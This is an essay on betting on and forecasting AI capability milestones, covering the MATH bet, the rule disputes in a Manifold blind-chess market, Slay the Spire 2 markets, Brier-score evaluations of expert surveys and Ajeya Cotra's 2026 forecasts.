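Barnett soon changed his mind about the list. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as difficult, and when he read the problems, he found that many were simple. The previous best score, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, a small and already outdated model. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, which were the break-even points. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December. In a retrospective, Barnett called the bet a bad one even for people who expected slow progress,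 and wrote that he was surprised so few had taken it.

One reason so few people took the 2030 bet may be that long bets tie up money. The person who put up $1,500 could end with at most $2,000 after about eight years, a gain of 33%, or 3.7% a year. Someone who could earn 7% a year elsewhere would have about $2,580 by then, so they should have declined the bet even if they were certain of winning. The small number of takers was therefore poor evidence that people doubted rapid progress.

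People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe have a further reason to decline a bet, since they would have no use for their winnings. The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky solved this by having Caplan pay at the start. Yudkowsky will repay him, plus his winnings, if the world is still here in 2030. Barnett and Besiroglu offered a series of two-year contracts instead. Bettors can also keep their money until the bet ends, but then the winner has to trust the loser to pay.

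### A specimen bet on tasting

The following bet uses the fair test for electronic tongues described earlier, with every part filled in. One side bets that a machine can pass (YES), and the other bets that it can't (NO).

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Eligible systems | One machine, which the YES side nominates by 1 October 2028. It may use any program, including a language model, but only sensors that touch the liquid. |
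| Task | The judge lists 20 soft drinks and juices by brand, including at least five pairs of the same kind, such as two colas. In Part 1, the machine receives 30 sets of three cups, two with one drink from a pair and one with the other, and picks the odd cup. In Part 2, it receives 60 cups in random order: two of each listed drink, and one each of 20 unlisted drinks. It gives each cup a brand from the list or answers "none of these". The judge serves every drink flat and at 20°C, and takes matching cups from different bottles. |
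| Permitted help | The team receives the list 60 days before the test and may train the machine on any bottles except those bought for the test. During the test, people may only move cups and clean sensors. The machine may contact a language model over the internet but may not search the web. |
| Threshold | At least 16 of the 30 odd cups, 32 of the 40 cups of listed drinks, and 16 of the 20 cups of unlisted drinks. |
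| Number of attempts | One session. The judge may allow one repeat if equipment fails, but only before anyone sees the answers. |
| Evidence | Uncut video of the session, all the sensor readings, and a copy of the machine's own software, which the team gives the judge before the judge buys the test bottles. |
| Deadline | The session must end by 31 December 2028. NO wins if the YES side nominates no machine or the machine doesn't appear. |
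| Judge | A food scientist whom both sides accept and who has no stake in the result. A substitute, named when the bet is signed, takes over if the judge withdraws. |
| Stakes | YES puts up $1,000 and NO puts up $3,000. A third party keeps the money in a savings account, and the winner receives all of it with interest. |

The sensor rule excludes electronic noses and cameras that recognise a drink by its color. The pairs prevent a machine from passing Part 1 just by distinguishing drinks as different as water and tomato juice. The judge chooses the drinks because the YES side would prefer very different ones and the NO side might pick very similar ones, such as 20 colas.

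The limit of one session matters because repeated attempts would raise the chance of reaching the threshold. A machine that names listed drinks correctly 70% of the time has about an 11% chance of getting at least 32 out of 40 right. With five attempts at that part, it would have a 44% chance of doing so at least once.

With $1,000 from the YES side against $3,000 from the NO side, the YES side breaks even if the machine's chance is 1,000/4,000, or 25%. If the YES side estimates the chance at 30%, it expects to gain $200. If the NO side estimates it at only 15%, it expects to gain $400, so both have a reason to sign. If the YES side's estimate were only 12%, it would need better odds. If the NO side put up $9,000 against the same $1,000, the YES side would break even at 10%, and the NO side would still expect to gain if it estimated the chance at 5%.

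## What happens when a result does not fit the wording of a bet?

The judge has to choose between the literal wording and its apparent purpose, and that choice can decide who gets paid. For example, Manifold has a market on whether a large language model will beat a super grandmaster at blind chess by the end of 2028. The market's creator has added or changed rules at least seven times since it opened in February 2023, but traders could still disagree about whether a win counts.

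### How the rules grew

The first version, little more than a sentence long, required a large language model to beat a super grandmaster while playing blind chess "by 2028". A super grandmaster meant one rated above 2700 in classical chess, the slow form of the game. The creator, who uses the name MP, could ignore "fun games", such as one in which the grandmaster played a joke opening. The description didn't define a language model, specify what help it could have, or make clear which player had to play blind.

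On 28 March 2023, MP admitted that the market had grown fast with an unclear description, and said its purpose was to find out whether a general intelligence can play chess without anyone building it to do so. MP would decide whether a system counted as a language model by what its developers and the media called it. The model could reason at any length but could have no help from outside its weights, the numbers set by training, so chess engines and databases of games were excluded. MP also promised never to bet on the market and offered refunds to anyone with open bets who felt betrayed.

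In January 2025, a trader objected that a company could add a simple chatbot to a chess engine and call the result a language model. MP replied on Manifold that the label alone wouldn't be enough, and that a reputable outlet such as The Verge would have to report the system as a language model. The trader was not satisfied, on the grounds that outlets print what makes them money.

The meaning of "blind" caused more trouble. The market's title mentions only chess, and in July 2025 some traders on Manifold were surprised to find in the description that the game had to be played blind. One had assumed that this applied only to the model, since language models usually receive moves as text anyway. MP had ruled in June that both players must communicate their moves in standard notation, but a grandmaster can do that while looking at a board. A reply in the Manifold comments, apparently written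 by MP in 2024, had stated more clearly that neither player sees the board and both have to keep track of it mentally, but the description did not include this.

The rulings in the description are AI-written summaries of MP's comments, which adds another source of error. One trader called the summary of the June ruling bad. The wording is also slightly inconsistent. The description requires a rating "above 2,700", but under a later summary, exactly 2700 is enough. The title now gives the end of 2028 as the deadline, but the description still has "by 2028", which could mean before that year begins.

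Three rulings in September 2025 allowed any time limit, reasoning models, and parallel copies of the same model working together. In December, MP ruled out chess programs written by the model.

The price has moved a lot over the same period. It was 34% in April 2023, according to Astral Codex Ten, whose author, Scott Alexander, thought the true chance was lower. Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a list of MP's markets, shows it at 42% in June 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. By then, 2,172 people had traded.

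| Date | Price | Latest change to the rules |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 34% | purpose stated, outside help banned |
| December 2024 | 63% | none |
| January 2025 | 67% | media outlets decide what is a language model |
| July 2025 | 53% | both players must use notation |
| September 2025 | 56% | parallel copies of a model allowed |
| February 2026 | 43% | chess programs written by the model banned |
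| March 2026 | 48% | none |
| June 2026 | 42% | none known |

The table can't show how much of each movement was due to the rules. Between September 2025 and February 2026, for example, MP banned self-written programs, but traders also saw new models play badly, and the deadline drew closer.

### A chess engine inside the model

Queen, the small language model joined to the Leela chess network, has a rating close to that of the median grandmaster, based on games against engines. If a stronger version beat a super grandmaster, both sides of the market could cite Bhaskar and colleagues' description of Queen as a "chess-language model". The ban on outside help doesn't clearly exclude Queen, because Leela's weights are part of it. Those weights make up only 240 million of its roughly 4 billion parameters, so by size Queen is mostly a language model, though much of its chess ability comes from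 Leela.

Two other rules count against it. MP wants a system that nobody built specially for chess, but Queen's developers gave it dedicated tokens for the 64 squares and 12 types of piece. Queen also can't play blind, because it needs the position in FEN, and a separate program that converted the moves into FEN would be outside help. The market should therefore resolve NO for a system like Queen, though a headline in The Verge about a "language model" would put MP under pressure.

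A harder case would arise if a large AI company built a similar network into its general-purpose chatbot. The media would call the chatbot a language model, it could talk about any subject, and its chess ability would be in its own weights. On Manifold, MP described extra training on chess as a grey area, but thought a model that could no longer hold a conversation about anything else would probably be a chess engine. The chatbot would pass that test, though Queen might not. If a model could beat a top grandmaster but didn't know the capital of France, MP would decide then how to classify it.

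### A strong model and no blind game

If a model beats grandmasters who can see the board, and nobody arranges a blind game, the written rules imply that the bet resolves NO. One trader called this outcome awkward but unavoidable, given how often commenters insist that the grandmaster must play blind.

It is also quite likely, because a grandmaster has little reason to accept a handicap against a dangerous opponent. MP pointed out on Manifold that Magnus Carlsen had already played ChatGPT under exactly the market's conditions, but another trader replied that Carlsen could do so because nobody thought he might lose. Grandmasters will probably be least willing to play once models are good enough to win.

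MP has some room to decide otherwise. Playing blindfolded weakens a grandmaster, by about 200 rating points in one trader's estimate, which would lower their expected score against an otherwise equal opponent from 50% to 24%. A model that worked from the moves alone and beat a grandmaster who could see the board would therefore have done something harder than the market requires. MP could count that win under the June 2025 ruling, which mentions only notation. This reasoning does not apply if the model received the position in FEN, as in most chess tests.

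### One win in fifty games

A model that wins one serious game and loses 49 would satisfy the written rules, because they don't mention a match. MP said on Manifold that the market would have resolved YES if Carlsen had lost his game against ChatGPT in a Chess.com video.

By the Elo formula, a player who scores one point in 50 games against opponents rated 2700 is performing at about 2024, the level of a strong club player. The market also sets no limit on the number of attempts, and one trader thought that 10,000 games would almost guarantee a win.

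The lack of a time limit helps too. Grandmasters make more mistakes in very fast games, and one trader argued that a win at such speeds would resolve the market for boring reasons. MP doubted that extremely fast games were practical when both players have to exchange moves in notation.

MP can only decide whether the winning game was a "fun game", and has set a high bar for excluding one. An unusual opening or quick, casual play is not enough. This fits poorly with MP's later remark about wanting to see chess "at Super GM level", since a single win in 50 games is far below that level. YES is still the likely outcome, because the comment about Carlsen specifically answered this question.

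### A chess program written during the game

The December 2025 ruling clearly implies that the bet resolves NO if the model writes a chess program and uses it to choose moves. The original wording was less clear, because a program the model wrote from its own knowledge arguably came from its weights. A trader on Manifold gave a good reason for excluding such programs: people don't get a higher chess rating for writing an engine that plays better than they do.

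A model may still search through possible moves in its own text, with no limit on length, so it could write out a chess algorithm and follow it step by step without running any code. One trader guessed that following Deep Blue's program this way would take at least ten billion tokens per move, which is impractical. A much simpler procedure, such as listing a few good moves, imagining the replies and comparing the results, is how people think about chess anyway. MP would have to judge only cases in between, such as a model that memorised a compact engine and worked through it line by line.

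Finding out what the model did could be harder than applying the rule. A trader predicted that by 2028 commercial models would be so integrated with other software that outsiders couldn't tell whether one had used an engine. The rules don't require a log of the model's actions, so MP might have to rely on the developer's word.

### Rewording the question

Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, give an 80% probability that "a general frontier language model" will beat a super grandmaster by the end of 2028. The words "general" and "frontier" exclude Queen and other small models trained for chess. The new forecast also drops the blind condition, so it no longer depends on a grandmaster agreeing to an unusual handicap.

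However, it doesn't specify the number of games, whether code is allowed, or who decides. Ren and Khoja can be much more precise. For a question on whether AI can spot illegal handling of the pieces in chess videos, they require the system to miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations.

The rules of a rival market on Manifold fall in between. The model must be able to do more than play chess, and it can't use another kind of engine, a calculator or a Python script. The game can take any form.

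| Result | MP's market | Rival market | Ren and Khoja's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system like Queen wins | probably NO | probably NO | NO |
| A model beats a grandmaster who can see the board | NO, unless MP relaxes "blind" | YES | YES |
| A model wins one game in fifty | YES | probably YES | unclear |
| A model writes and runs a chess program | NO | NO | unclear |

Removing the blind condition should make YES more likely, so the rival market should have had a higher price than MP's. But the two were almost equal in autumn 2025, at 55% and 56%. Perhaps traders thought somebody would stage a blind game, but the rival had only 69 traders, who may have copied the larger market's price.

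The difference between Ren and Khoja's 80% and the 43% on Manifold two months later is also hard to interpret. Someone could accept their 80% but see only a 50% chance that a model good enough to win would get a qualifying blind game and win it. That person would put MP's market at 40%, so the gap could exist even if everyone agreed on how well models will play chess.

### *Slay the Spire 2*, "when it's released"

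The phrase "when it's released" is similarly ambiguous in Manifold's *Will an AI be able to beat ascension 0*, a market on *Slay the Spire 2* that had five traders and a price of 25% in July 2025. The market closes in 2027, so a trader could reasonably have thought that a win at any time before then would count. But the creator had clarified in late June that the AI had to win within a few days of the game's release. This greatly changes the task, because programs for the first game relied on simulating huge numbers of positions, and the creator doubted that anyone could build such a program for a new game so quickly.

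The release date is also ambiguous. Mega Crit's *Slay the Spire 2 Releases in Early Access on March 5, 2026!* (2026) announced a version that players could buy while the developer was still working on it. If that was the release, the window closed within days. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 won no games in the $100 test just after launch, which suggests that the bet resolves NO, although somebody else may have succeeded.

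If "released" means the finished game, the window may not have opened yet. PC Gamer's *Slay the Spire 2 dev rejects the concept of deadlines* reports that Mega Crit plans to add a "true victory" but won't commit to dates. When the finished game comes out, an AI system would start with many months of guides and practice, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has already won 6 of 10 runs at the easiest level of the unfinished game. The answer would almost certainly be YES, unless a new ending made the game much harder. The bet's wording therefore gives opposite results depending on what counts as a release.

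A later market, Manifold's *LLM agent is able to reliably beat Slay the Spire 2*, has far more detailed rules. The agent must win three randomly generated runs in a row before the end of 2027, and must defeat any final boss the developer adds. Its initial instructions can't specify a strategy, and it can't consult a "solver", a program that scores the state of the game.

Traders found gaps even in these rules. One pointed out that a language model also judges the state of the game, so it was a solver by the creator's definition. Another said they would have been more impressed by a model that built a good solver than by one that stumbled through three runs.

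A third noticed that three wins in a row don't prove reliability. An agent that wins 10% of its runs needs 1,110 runs on average to get such a streak, so someone could win the bet by running a cheap model enough times. The creator called that outcome "spiritually unsatisfying" and warned that more rules might follow. The creator wanted an agent with a better than 75% chance of achieving the streak in two or three hours, but traders can't tell whether that is a rule or only guidance.

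### Where the wording fails

If a bet doesn't define the kind of system it covers, the outcome can depend on what people call that system. One trader in MP's market worried that the media would stop calling reasoning models "language models", in which case a success might not count. Another preferred a question about whichever models ranked in the top three on a public leaderboard. That definition would still work if the name changed, provided the leaderboard still existed.

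Undefined conditions are easier to fix, but only if somebody notices them. MP's rules don't cover illegal moves, which language models have often made. One trader expected a time penalty first, then a loss after the third illegal move. Another argued that a player who breaks the rules can't have beaten anyone at chess. A third joked that invented moves should count because they are valid in a popular video series.

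Bettors need a fallback in case nobody stages the event they bet on. They could agree to accept a game without the blindfold, pay a grandmaster to play, or cancel the bet if no game takes place. They could also count a system's ability even if nobody demonstrates it, as Marcus and Brundage do in their bet on ten tasks.

No wording entirely removes the judge's discretion. MP has no money at stake, which is a clear advantage over a judge who also bets. But MP has called the market "my biggest hope for long timelines" and dislikes the idea that superintelligence is close, so MP has a preference about the result. An unpopular ruling would be easier to accept from a panel, or from a judge with no strong views on AI.

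### Strict wording or evident intent?

The best argument for strict wording is that traders stake money on the words. Someone who bet on NO because grandmasters would avoid blind games may have analysed the market correctly. If a model beat a grandmaster who could see the board and MP resolved YES because that was close enough, this trader would lose money despite relying on the rules as written. Strict wording also makes a price more useful to outsiders, who can't know how a judge will interpret an unusual case.

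The intent behind a bet is also often less clear than it seems. One trader thought MP's market was about the thinking part of chess, and inferred that the players should have plenty of time. MP disagreed, and would find a model's win remarkable even if the grandmaster had only one minute on the clock.

On the other hand, nobody can write a rule for every case, and strict wording rewards people who look for loopholes. For example, a company could satisfy a carelessly worded bet about language models with a chess engine that greets its opponent in English. Hardly anyone who made the bet would consider that a fair YES, and a judge who follows the bet's purpose can reject it even if the judge did not foresee it.

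The two approaches conflict less often than this suggests, because a bet's description can include its purpose. MP's description has included one since March 2023, so a ruling against a disguised chess engine would follow both the wording and the intent. It is probably fairest to apply a clear rule even when the result is disappointing, and to use the stated purpose when the rules don't cover the case. By that standard, the bet should resolve NO if the win is against a grandmaster who can see the board, because the description requires blind chess and traders have had years to take that into account.

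A judge should also make rulings before the event, while nobody knows which side they will help. Even then, a new rule changes the value of existing bets. Allowing parallel copies of a model made YES more likely, and banning self-written programs made it less likely. MP's 2023 offer of refunds handled this well, but it came six weeks after the market opened. The market now has more than 2,000 traders and about 1.9 million units of play money traded, so a similar offer would be much harder to honour.

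## How accurate have forecasts of these milestones been?

Forecasts of AI milestones have been slightly better than guessing, with errors in both directions. Researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted the overall pace of progress over the next six years fairly accurately. A similar group surveyed in 2022 expected much slower progress than occurred, while many well-known predictions about 2025 were too optimistic.

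### Scoring a forecast

One way to check a forecaster is to collect all the events they gave the same chance and count how many happened. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about 80% of the events they gave an 80% chance will have happened. This check requires many forecasts, because a single 80% forecast is compatible with either outcome.

The Brier score reduces a record to one number. For each forecast, p is the stated probability and o is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average squared difference over all N forecasts:

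B = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

Suppose someone makes two 80% forecasts and only one comes true:

```
80% forecast, event happens:          (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
80% forecast, event does not happen:  (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64
```

The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.34. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. Even perfectly calibrated forecasts can average above zero. For example, 80% forecasts that come true exactly 80% of the time average 0.16.

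### The 2016 survey

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 they contacted, 352 replied. The survey asked about 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, eight of them about games. Each researcher saw four at random, so no milestone received more than 52 answers.

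The researchers estimated when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), half of them gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

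These questions are logically the same, but the answers often conflicted. One milestone was to beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they had played. The first group's median estimate was that this would have an even chance of happening within 8.5 years, but the second group's median estimate of the chance within ten years was 10%. Grace and colleagues averaged the two kinds of answer to get 17.6 years.

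The table shows the first group's dates for the game milestones and the dates from a 2022 repeat of the survey. The last two columns come from a scoring by Levermore (2023).

| Milestone | Even chance by (2016 survey) | Even chance by (2022 survey) | Chance used in scoring | Reached by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 90% | yes |
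| Beat the best humans at new levels of *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2024 | 50% | no |
| Beat the best *StarCraft II* players half the time, from video of the screen | 2021 | 2025 | 50% | no |
| Beat novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes' training | 2021 | 2027 | 50% | no |
| Beat the best Go players with no more practice than they have had | 2024 | 2032 | 10% | no |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games, without game-specific knowledge | 2026 | 2027 | 10% | no |
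| Match a novice at a random computer game within ten minutes | 2026 | 2032 | 10% | no |
| Explain a machine's moves in any game it plays well | 2026 | 2031 | 10% | yes |

Levermore judged that AI had reached ten of the 32 milestones by February 2023, and estimated that the experts had expected about nine. He used only the first group's answers, because the second group's earliest date was 2026. He took the probabilities for 5.5 years after the survey, to allow for the year in the definition of "feasible". He rounded most of them down to the nearest figure the experts had given, and counted any below 10% as 10%.

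The experts' Brier score was 0.21. By a count from Levermore's table, six of the 24 milestones he scored at 10% had happened, as had three of the seven at 50% and the only one at 90%. The experts' low forecasts look too cautious, partly because Levermore rounded them. For example, the experts gave AI a 10% chance of writing simple Python code within three years and a 50% chance within ten, so he scored that forecast at 10%.

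Levermore also tested how the experts would have scored if they had expected every milestone sooner or later. Their score would have been about 0.27 if their predicted waits had been 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if the waits had been shorter by the same factor. This suggests that they had the pace about right, but the test is rough because many answers were round numbers such as five years, so a small shift moves several milestones past the cut-off at once.

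The experts predicted the overall pace better than they predicted which milestones would come first. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 milestones would happen, and gave each a 31% chance, would have matched the experts' score of 0.21. Nobody in 2016 knew how many would happen, though, so getting the pace right was still an achievement. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

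### Disputed verdicts

The game-explanation milestone required AI to explain why a machine played as it did, in a way that seemed "concise and complete" to someone without expertise. Levermore at first judged that no system had reached it. A commenter on his post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, described part of a chess game in which ChatGPT explained all its moves until it began to make impossible ones. Levermore then played Scrabble with ChatGPT and asked it to imagine watching another program play the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. He found its explanations clear and decided that the milestone had been met.

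"No" was probably the better verdict for 2023. The milestone's wording partly supports him, because an explanation can feel complete to a layman without being true. But the milestone covers any game that a machine plays well, and it requires an explanation of the moves the machine really chose. ChatGPT explained its own moves in one game and imaginary moves in another. Even Queen, which researchers later built to explain chess moves, sometimes describes tactics that aren't on the board.

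That change would improve the experts' overall score from 0.21 to 0.19 and their score on the eight game milestones from 0.20 to 0.10.

The *StarCraft* verdict was also disputed. Levermore changed his from yes to no because AlphaStar, which had beaten 99.8% of human players, was not clearly better than the very best. Another commenter replied that a lab could probably have closed the gap by letting the program act faster and training it to read the screen. The experts lose 0.25 on this question either way, because they put the chance at 50%.

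A third argument was about whether AI could write a high-school history essay that would get high marks. Levermore said no because he couldn't find a good enough example. He later changed his mind because of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, but it came out after his cut-off. Changing his answer to yes would worsen the experts' score to 0.24, barely better than answering 50% to everything.

The experts gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best *Angry Birds* players within six years, but it hadn't happened by 2023. Levermore thinks the main reason is that no lab seriously tried. The experts were forecasting what would be feasible, so their forecast is hard to score if nobody attempts the task.

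### How the dates moved

Later surveys make the 2016 result look partly lucky. In 2022, the same research group put the same questions to a new set of researchers, and the forecast dates for all eight game milestones moved later. Alexander graded both surveys in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found that the experts were too early on six milestones and too late on six in 2016, but too late on nine and too early on none in 2022.

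Some of those nine milestones had already happened when the researchers answered. The median date for winning at poker was 2027, although a program called Pluribus had beaten professionals in 2019. Respondents may have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about the past, and so read the milestones as requiring something harder. But this can't explain their answers on five other milestones, for which the median forecasts ranged from four to ten years. By Alexander's account, ChatGPT reached those five about three months after the survey.

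Alexander suspects that many respondents were describing how hard a problem seemed rather than predicting a date. A researcher might say "about five years" in any year to mean that a problem is hard but solvable. The predicted dates would have moved six years between 2016 and 2022 if everyone did this, and not at all if everyone had a fixed date in mind. The median movement was three years, halfway between the two.

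Forecast dates have sometimes moved earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers surveyed by a different team in 2019 expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had. The original group's October 2023 survey, conducted after ChatGPT's release, had 2,778 respondents. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that 21 of the 32 dates had moved earlier since 2022 and 11 had moved later, for an average change of one year earlier. But 15 of the 18 tasks they compared with the 2016 survey still had later dates than in that survey.

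Two of the ten-year forecasts from 2016, which ran to mid-2026, now look far too low. The median respondent gave AI a 5% chance of routinely proving theorems fit for top journals and a 5% chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for students. By August 2026, according to Planned Obsolescence, several AI systems had perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and AI agents had settled more than a dozen open research questions.

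### Ten forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, published ten forecasts about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. She gave five tasks about an 80% chance each and five harder ones about 20% each, so she expected about five successes (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). The table shows her verdicts as of 13 August.

| Task | Chance | Verdict in August |
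|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon or a similarly difficult game at least as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | done |
| Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, including invitations, food and decorations | 80% | unclear |
| Make a coherent four-minute video with at least two characters from a one-paragraph prompt | 80% | not yet, but close |
| Make a visual novel (a simple game of choices) with two hours of play, as good as the worst that sell on the games store Steam | 80% | probably done |
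| Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 IMO | 80% | done |
| Win at *Slay the Spire 2* about as often as a top player | 20% | not done |
| Organise a typical wedding for 100 guests | 20% | far from done |
| Make a film of more than ten minutes that Cotra could not easily tell from those shown at festivals | 20% | not done |
| Make a text adventure with ten hours of play as good as *Counterfeit Monkey*, or a visual novel clearly better than *Long Live the Queen* | 20% | not done |
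| Write, from scratch, a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference could publish | 20% | ambiguous, but done "in spirit" |

That makes two clear successes, one probable one and two uncertain cases, with four and a half months left. Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics and roughly on schedule in logistics and video.

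The verdict on the mathematics paper was ambiguous because critics doubted that AI agents could explain their results well enough to write the paper themselves. But Cotra had mostly been thinking of the mathematics rather than the writing, and AI has solved much more famous problems since August, so "done" is now the more natural verdict.

With ten questions, changing one verdict moves the Brier score by 0.06, which is large compared with the 0.16 Cotra would average if her probabilities were exactly right.

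### The two game forecasts

For the Pokémon task, Cotra ruled out special training for the game and any harness that helped more than the one in the Claude broadcasts. Her evidence was Claude Opus 4.7's win and Fable 5's run through *FireRed*, which took about 50 hours and used a harness minimal enough to meet her condition.

Whether Fable 5 played as well as a ten-year-old is harder to judge, because Cotra had no record of how long children take. She thought 50 hours was close. She also estimated that a child's brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, while a frontier model uses perhaps 4 × 10^11 per token, so Fable 5 seemed to her much more efficient at learning the game.

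The child's figure is per second and the model's is per token, so the conclusion depends on how many tokens the model processed. To use as much computing as the child, the model would need to process 10^15 / (4 × 10^11) = 2,500 tokens per second, or 450 million over 50 hours. At the pace of qingze's test, about 12 seconds per decision, that is 30,000 tokens per decision. A model that reread a long record before every move could come close to that. Cotra may be right, but nobody outside Anthropic can check because the company hasn't published the number of tokens.

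The argument also leaves out Fable 5's training, which probably included guides to this game. Cotra is interested in games mainly because they show whether a system can learn as it plays, and the *FireRed* run is weak evidence of that. But the forecast came true as worded, because it didn't exclude prior knowledge of the game or mention efficiency.

The *Slay the Spire 2* forecast was stricter because it assumed a generic harness and a model that had not trained on guides to the game. In January, the standard was the win rate of "a top player". The August version specified a top player with 50 hours of practice and gave the AI a similar amount. The new standard is clearer but probably easier to meet, since the best players have practised for much longer.

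Cotra judged that the task had not been done. The best evidence then available was the AgenticSTS project, whose agent won 6 of 10 runs at the easiest level and none of 21 at Ascension 2, two levels up. The agent also used a harness designed for the game, which the forecast didn't allow. Cotra acknowledged that the agent probably hadn't practised as long as a person would, but doubted that more practice would have brought it to the top human level.

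Results since August are much better but don't change the verdict. In Epoch AI's tests, GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest difficulty, compared with an estimated 95% for the best human players. A top player with only 50 hours of practice would presumably win less than 95% of runs, but no published figure shows how many. By October, Astra may have trained on months of writing about the game. If so, the January wording would require a newer game of similar complexity.

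### Errors in the other direction

*2025 in AI predictions* evaluates 12 public predictions about AI in 2025 and judges nine of them too optimistic. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Another forecaster expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult academic questions, by the end of the year, but the best model reached about 37%.

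The review judged one sceptical prediction correct. Gary Marcus had said that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. Only the reading task seemed possibly within reach. A commenter argued that Claude Opus 4.5 could probably already do another, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, but that would still leave the total well below four.

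The 12 predictions are a convenience sample, and the review notes that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive progress. Only one prediction included a numerical probability, so it is the only one with a Brier score. It gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics during 2025, and its score is 0.36.

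Forecasters who answered a fixed list of questions did better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, their median forecast for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems, was 1.1, and the actual score was 1.13. For SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was 88% and the actual score was 80.9%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

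Experts have also underestimated progress on benchmarks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, though only on problems from a single calendar quarter.

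Cotra overestimated AI scores on almost every benchmark in her forecasts for 2025. By early March, she had found that one of her main forecasts for 2026, for the length of programming tasks that AI can complete half the time, was too low. A forecaster's past errors may therefore be a poor guide to whether the next forecast will be too high or too low.

### Few questions, chosen and scored by interested people

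Ten forecasts are too few to separate a good forecaster from a mediocre one. If each of Cotra's five likelier tasks had an 80% chance of success, at least four would succeed 74% of the time. If the chance were only 60%, that would still happen 34% of the time. Both figures assume that the tasks are independent, but a year of fast progress would help with all of them, so ten related forecasts provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones would.

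Many forecasters also score themselves. Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, gave himself a Brier score of 0.22, and Cotra judged all ten of her own forecasts. Neither seems to have been generous, but both had to interpret questions they had written. Several of Cotra's depend on her taste, such as whether she would consider a game as good as *Counterfeit Monkey*. An outside judge could apply the IMO criterion as well as she could, but would be less able to decide whether a game met her standard.

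Cotra used two AI models, Fable and Sol, to help score the forecasts, and their assessments sometimes differed. In Fable's assessment, an AI had probably organised a children's party somewhere without anyone reporting it, while in Sol's the task was not yet done. Fable also assessed the video forecast as met at first, but when Cotra asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. Models can search for evidence quickly, but Fable was helping to score a forecast that depended on its own Pokémon run. A person who hadn't made the forecasts would be a better check.

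The choice of tasks may matter most. Cotra notes that she picked hers partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI. This is probably in part because developers can train a system by trial and error when a program can check the result. Her two clearest successes fit this pattern, since a game has an ending and an olympiad problem has a marking scheme. She judged the wedding task, which has neither, far from done.

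The tendency for AI to master easily specified tasks first has exceptions. A win rate in *Slay the Spire 2* is as easy to specify as any milestone on the list, and AI still hasn't matched the best players. But if the tendency generally holds, forecasters could be right about most of their milestones and still predict too early a date for AI to manage work that is hard to write down as a test.

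## Which milestones can be judged without assuming anything about general intelligence?

People can judge a milestone without assuming anything about general intelligence if they can see whether a system has reached it, know the exact conditions, and would all give the same verdict. Finishing *Pokémon Red* with a named harness comes close to this standard. "Tasting like a sommelier" falls far short of it, and "learning almost any new video game" would need much more detail to meet it.

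Anyone could watch the broadcast and confirm that Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* without relying on a theory of intelligence. Concluding that it can plan requires a further premise, such as that no system can finish the game without planning. That premise is false as it stands, because PokeBotBad, a hand-written program from 2017, could finish the game using what its author had worked out in advance.

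It is more plausible to assume only that a general-purpose model can't finish the game without planning if nobody trained it on the game and the harness doesn't do the planning. But relying on this assumption requires knowing how the developer trained the model and what the harness did, and the Hall of Fame scene shows neither. Calling the model "near human-level" also requires choosing which humans to compare it with and giving a reason to think that skill at this game carries over to other tasks.

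### Three questions

Three questions show whether a milestone can stand without premises of this kind:

1. Can an observer see the end state?
2. Do the rules fix the conditions?
3. Would two strangers give the same verdict?

The table applies them to eight milestones as people usually word them.

| Milestone | End state visible? | Conditions fixed? | Strangers agree? | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
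| Finish *Pokémon Red* with a named harness | yes | nearly | yes | the harness version, a ban on changing it during the run, and a count of attempts |
| Play as well as a ten-year-old | no | no | no | a named game, a group of children who have played it, and a measure such as hours to the end |
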